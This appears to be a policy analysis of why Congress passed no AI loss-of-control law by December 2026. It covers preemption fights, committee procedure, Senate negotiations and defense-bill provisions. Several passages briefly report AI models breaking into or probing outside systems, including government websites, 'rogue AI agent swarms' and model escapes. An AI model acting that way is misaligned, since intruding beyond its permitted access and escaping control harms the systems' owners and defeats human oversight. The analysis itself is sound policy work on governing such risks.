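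Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding state law in exchange. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he told Roll Call. He thought the draft fell short because states had already done more than it would on subjects such as child safety. The sponsors largely met that objection in July by leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states.

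Safety groups opposed the June draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported objections from industry, civil society and labor. Companies that wanted preemption did not necessarily want to accept outside audits in exchange. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but told Roll Call that the audits could put trade secrets at risk.

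Carson is right that the states acted first, and much of the FRONTIER Act is copied from their laws. But state laws do less about loss of control than their defenders suggest, because the clauses written specifically for it apply only after someone has died or been injured. The laws have been more useful in making developers publish their safety frameworks, though California can do little about a framework that is too vague.

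The choice therefore depends heavily on what one expects Congress to do after its first law. If Congress updated the rules every year or two, section 9 would do little harm. If it left them unchanged for a decade, as it has with many other technology laws, a permanent ceiling could leave the country with the loss-of-control rules of 2026 while models became far more capable. The June draft's three-year limit and Trahan's floor both protect against that. The limit would give companies one national rule temporarily, while the floor would let states respond to the next escape immediately.

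## Why no bill had become law by December 2026

The fight over preempting state law only partly explains why Congress has not passed a law on loss of control, though it is the most familiar explanation. Knapp warned in August 2026 that the fight could "derail" a federal framework, and it did make the 2026 bills harder to pass. But the proposals of 2023 and 2024 stalled before preemption dominated the debate, and the Risk Evaluation Act had been in committee for 14 months by early December even though it would not override any state law.

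### How far each proposal got

| Proposal | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Nuclear launch bill, April 2023 | Introduced; lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Its sponsors never introduced it as a bill |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | Cleared the Senate Commerce Committee; lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Became the bill in the next row |
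| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Introduced; lapsed within weeks |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | In the Senate Commerce Committee; its sponsors were asking for a floor vote on September 15, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft; its sponsors moved the frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | In two House committees, with no vote on its record as of September 9; Trahan announced a revision on November 19 |
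| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill, 2026 | Under negotiation; talks at a standstill on September 29 |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | Cruz blocked a request to pass it on September 29 |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Discussion draft, published December 2 |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Proposed by Senator Schiff in the first days of the month |

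By early December 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote on a bill that named loss of control, and there is no sign that a committee had voted on one. Thune and Klobuchar's first bill went further than any other proposal, but it did not cover loss of control.

Most bills fail. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, introduced roughly 16,000 bills and enacted fewer than 300, or under 2%. A bill can fail without determined opponents because nobody with power over the schedule makes it a priority. It is harder to explain why Congress did nothing in September 2026, when AI was leading the news and senators from both parties wanted a law.

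### The eleven bills that cleared committee

Saxena reported on September 17 that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer. The article's subheading describes a measure that sounds like the FRONTIER Act, with transparency rules, incident reports and outside audits, so a reader could easily conclude that the act was one of the 11.

The FRONTIER Act was almost certainly not marked up in committee. As of September 9, its record in the U.S. House of Representatives showed only its introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, both dated July 23. A month later one of its cosponsors, Subramanyam, was still asking for a first markup, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The Science Committee did hold a markup that summer, but it took place two days before Obernolte introduced the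 act, and *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (House Science Committee, 2026) lists three other bills.

Most of the 11 bills probably came from one session on June 25. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes ten bills that the Science Committee approved that day, most of them unanimously. One would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law. Others would support AI education, share computing power with university researchers and measure data centers' energy use.

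The bill that comes closest to addressing loss of control would have NIST run a voluntary program to track AI flaws and vulnerabilities. Developers could report an escaped model to the program but would not be required to.

The committee was nearly unanimous partly because it put off disagreements. Obernolte's CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. He called that "insufficient," offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, and withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the data center bill if she offered an amendment about effects on nearby communities. Disagreements would have been far harder to put off for a bill that puts duties on AI companies, overrides state laws and lets officials suspend a product.

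### The September warnings

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral. Other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke out. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

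New incidents kept the subject in the news. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including, in OpenAI's case, US and Australian government websites. On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Three days later, it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

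Solender pointed out that Congress still tends to legislate across party lines during crises. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack, it passed large bipartisan bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. By that pattern, September 2026 was a good moment for an AI bill, but Congress had little time to pass one. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, noted on September 11 that the House would meet for only one week before the November 3 election and the Senate for three.

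### What stopped the Senate bills

The bill that Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating with Cruz had the best chance of becoming law. Thune, as majority leader, controlled the floor, and Cruz chaired the committee that would hold the markup. Thune said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

But the two sides differed over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* on September 11. Thune described the dispute in an interview on September 23. His text would make companies responsible for reducing risks and require them to report serious ones, but testing models before release would be voluntary. Democrats wanted the tests to be mandatory. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wanted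 to let the Commerce Department write rules, which Thune thought could give the executive branch too much power. Klobuchar was trying to win over Cantwell and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware before reintroducing the bill, according to Kight (2026) in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*.

Both points matter for loss of control. Optional testing already existed through CAISI's agreements, so a bill that left it optional would have added little. An agency without rulemaking power could not settle what counts as a loss of control if Congress left the term undefined. But even if Cantwell had prevailed, the bill might not have addressed loss of control, because the tests she described in September would check for help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons.

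The talks had stalled by September 29. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was no agreement, that any markup would have to wait for the session after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that." The reported dispute with Anthropic had already put the bill on hold once.

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their existing bill, the Risk Evaluation Act, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. The bill was in Cruz's committee, which had not acted on it. Any senator can start a procedure that puts a bill on the Senate's calendar without a committee vote, but by custom only the majority leader calls bills up from there. If Thune had called up the bill and opponents had resisted, he would have needed 60 votes and probably most of a week of floor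 time, out of the three weeks left.

Thune had little reason to spend a week on the Risk Evaluation Act, because it centers on compulsory testing, which his own bill avoided. His deputy, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, told Roll Call on September 15 that he did not expect any AI proposal to get a vote in that work period, citing other priorities. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

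On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, without a committee vote or debate, but a single objection stops it. Warner's bill, which did not yet have a number, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

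Cruz objected to Warner's request to fast-track the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he would rather involve "independent judges," and that a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily. Warner could hardly have expected to succeed, since a contested bill almost never passes this way, but the request forced Cruz to give his reasons in public. Those reasons closely match the disputes in his own talks with Klobuchar. Lau and colleagues report that the bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped Democrats from fast-tracking that month.

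### What stopped the House bills

The FRONTIER Act needed action by two committees and then a place on the House schedule. Its six sponsors, three from each party, included Obernolte, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, had cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But the House met for only one week between Subramanyam's request for a markup and the election, and Speaker Johnson signaled that it would take no action on AI that week.

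Members then left early and would not return until after the midterms, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Before leaving, the House passed more than 70 bills in one week, including sanctions on Russia and Iran and the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns the cost of powering data centers, according to Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Passes 70+ Bills This Week* (2026). The House often passes large numbers of bills through a faster procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The FRONTIER Act was too contentious for that procedure, and no committee had prepared it for the ordinary one.

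Supporters of a House bill can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign it. The process is slow, partly because members can sign only after a committee has held the bill for 30 days on which the House meets. It would also have required many Republicans to defy both Johnson and the president a few weeks before an election.

The White House then gave Johnson an alternative to a law that he could support. After the September 29 meeting at which Trump and the technology executives signed their voluntary accord, Johnson praised the industry's "robust internal controls" but did not commit to any legislation. The accord said that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations.

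The two sides did not reach agreement in the session after the election. Trahan's November revision strengthened the bill's safety rules and let states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte had not formally backed it by December 4. The changes addressed criticism from the left but put at risk the Republican support that had made the bill unusual.

### Weighing the explanations

The dispute over preempting state law hurt 2026 bills both with and without preemption provisions. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and Knapp noted that more than 250 state lawmakers had come out against federal preemption. Cruz objected to Warner's bill, which left preemption out, partly on the ground that it had to deal with state laws. In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, so Congress had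 one more state system to override or work around. Preemption does not explain the failures of 2023 and 2024, before any state had a frontier-safety law to preempt.

Presidential opposition cannot explain why the 2023 and 2024 proposals stalled, because Joe Biden was president then and his own executive order had covered loss of control. It mattered more in 2026, when Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. No bill came close to reaching him for a veto, so his influence worked through Republicans who did not want to oppose him. It is unclear how firm he was. Thune, who had spoken with him privately, told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" and was partly reacting to public paranoia.

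**Control of the floor** best explains why the House did not pass the bill in September. Johnson had time for more than 70 bills but did not want this one. Floor control explains less about the Senate, where the majority leader was sponsoring a bill himself, and it does not explain 2024. Chuck Schumer controlled the Senate floor that year and had organized forums on AI risk, but Thune and Klobuchar's first bill never got a vote.

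**The 60-vote rule.** Republicans began the 119th Congress with 53 senators, so they needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60. That is why Cruz kept asking for bipartisan agreement and Klobuchar was looking for cosponsors. The rule made every concession harder to win. But the Senate never voted under it on a loss-of-control bill, and it doesn't apply to House or committee votes.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees and the Kill Switch Act to a third. The Senate sent Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act to the Commerce Committee, though the Energy Department would run its testing program. This spreads responsibility, and each extra committee is another place where a bill can stall. However, joint referrals are routine, and there is little public evidence that chairs fought over these bills. Competition between sponsors was a bigger obstacle, since Hawley's bill sat in a committee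 whose chairman was writing a different one.

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, on AI and many other subjects. Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which favors AI regulation and was co-founded by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

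Political committees can concentrate $100 million on selected races, and one of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Members of Congress could see that writing a frontier-safety law might bring a well-funded opponent. This plausibly made them cautious, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular vote or markup, and the heavy spending began too late to explain why no bill became law in 2023 or 2024. The companies also did not all lobby in the same direction. Amodei called Thune to discuss AI safety and Thune's bill before publishing his September essay.

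**Disagreement among supporters** is the explanation with the most direct evidence for the Senate, since Thune and Cruz both gave it themselves. In September 2026, Thune, Klobuchar, Cantwell, Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner all wanted some federal law on frontier models, but they disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory and whether an agency should write the rules. Supporters outside Congress were divided too. Safety groups had opposed the June draft because they said it did too little to justify overriding the states. By December, Trahan, Schiff and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act each had a different position on who should judge a model and whether the government should approve its release.

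The earlier proposals failed for simpler reasons, and produced little that preemption, lobbying or a hostile president could have blocked. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their 2023 framework into a bill. Romney and his colleagues turned theirs into one only in the last weeks of a Congress, too late for a hearing. Schumer's group spent months on forums and then asked the committees to write the legislation.

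### What Congress did pass

Sponsors had more success with narrow provisions in the annual defense authorization acts. Under the fiscal 2025 act, which became law in December 2024, US policy is that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

This policy statement covers some of the same ground as the 2023 nuclear launch bill but is weaker. The bill would have barred spending, whereas in a policy statement Congress tells the Pentagon what it wants without cutting off money for programs that don't comply.

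The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 told the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee is to develop policy on AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department a similar planning task for superintelligence. Congress therefore accepted part of their idea, but only for the military's own use of AI and without compulsory tests of private companies' models.

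Both provisions concern the government's conduct, which the armed services committees normally handle. They put no new duties on AI developers and don't affect state law, so few people had a reason to oppose them. The attempt to add preemption to the same fiscal 2026 act failed because it had none of those advantages. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill therefore works best when the proposal would not lose the larger bill any votes.

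Sponsors could use this route to pass a modest rule on loss of control. For example, Congress could let the Pentagon buy frontier models only from developers that agree to report escapes within 72 hours. The rule would bind only companies that wanted the contracts, but several leading developers do want them. The armed services committees could write it without settling the dispute over state law.

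By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the next defense act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That left little room for a new AI title that neither chamber had debated, and negotiators would have had to add it while the Senate's own AI talks were stalled.

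### What carries over to the next Congress

The Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will all lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. So will the bills the Science Committee approved in June, including the one on CAISI. The SAFE AI Act cannot lapse because its sponsors have only published a draft, which they can introduce in January.

Having to start over in a new Congress can delay a bill by more than a year. Thune and Klobuchar got their first bill through committee in 2024 and had still not reintroduced it in late September 2026. During that time the technology changed, the Democrats on the committee asked for more, and AI companies began to spend heavily on elections. Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce the Risk Evaluation Act on the first day of the next Congress, but they would still have to choose between waiting for the committee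 and asking the majority leader for floor time.

The midterms mainly affect who controls the House schedule, because the majority chooses the Speaker and the committee chairs. Before the election, Lieu had urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. However, Trump can still veto bills until January 2029, and a determined Senate minority can still block an ordinary bill that lacks 60 votes.

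Senators John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, both Democrats, have also proposed select and joint committees on AI. Creating one does not require the president's signature. The House can set up a select committee by simple majority, and the two chambers can create a joint committee by agreeing to the same resolution. But in the Senate, opponents can filibuster such a resolution as they can a bill.

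The value of a new committee would depend on its powers. The House's select committee on competition with China, created in 2023, could investigate and make recommendations but could not send bills to the floor. An AI committee with the same powers could question developers about escapes and collect evidence, but the FRONTIER Act's successor would still have to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

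The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, was much stronger. It had members from both chambers and could send legislation directly to each chamber, so a bill on nuclear reactors did not have to pass through several committees with different priorities. It also grew close to the industry and the agency it oversaw. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among the standing committees. To create a similar committee for AI, the chairs of the standing committees would have to give up some of their authority over the subject.
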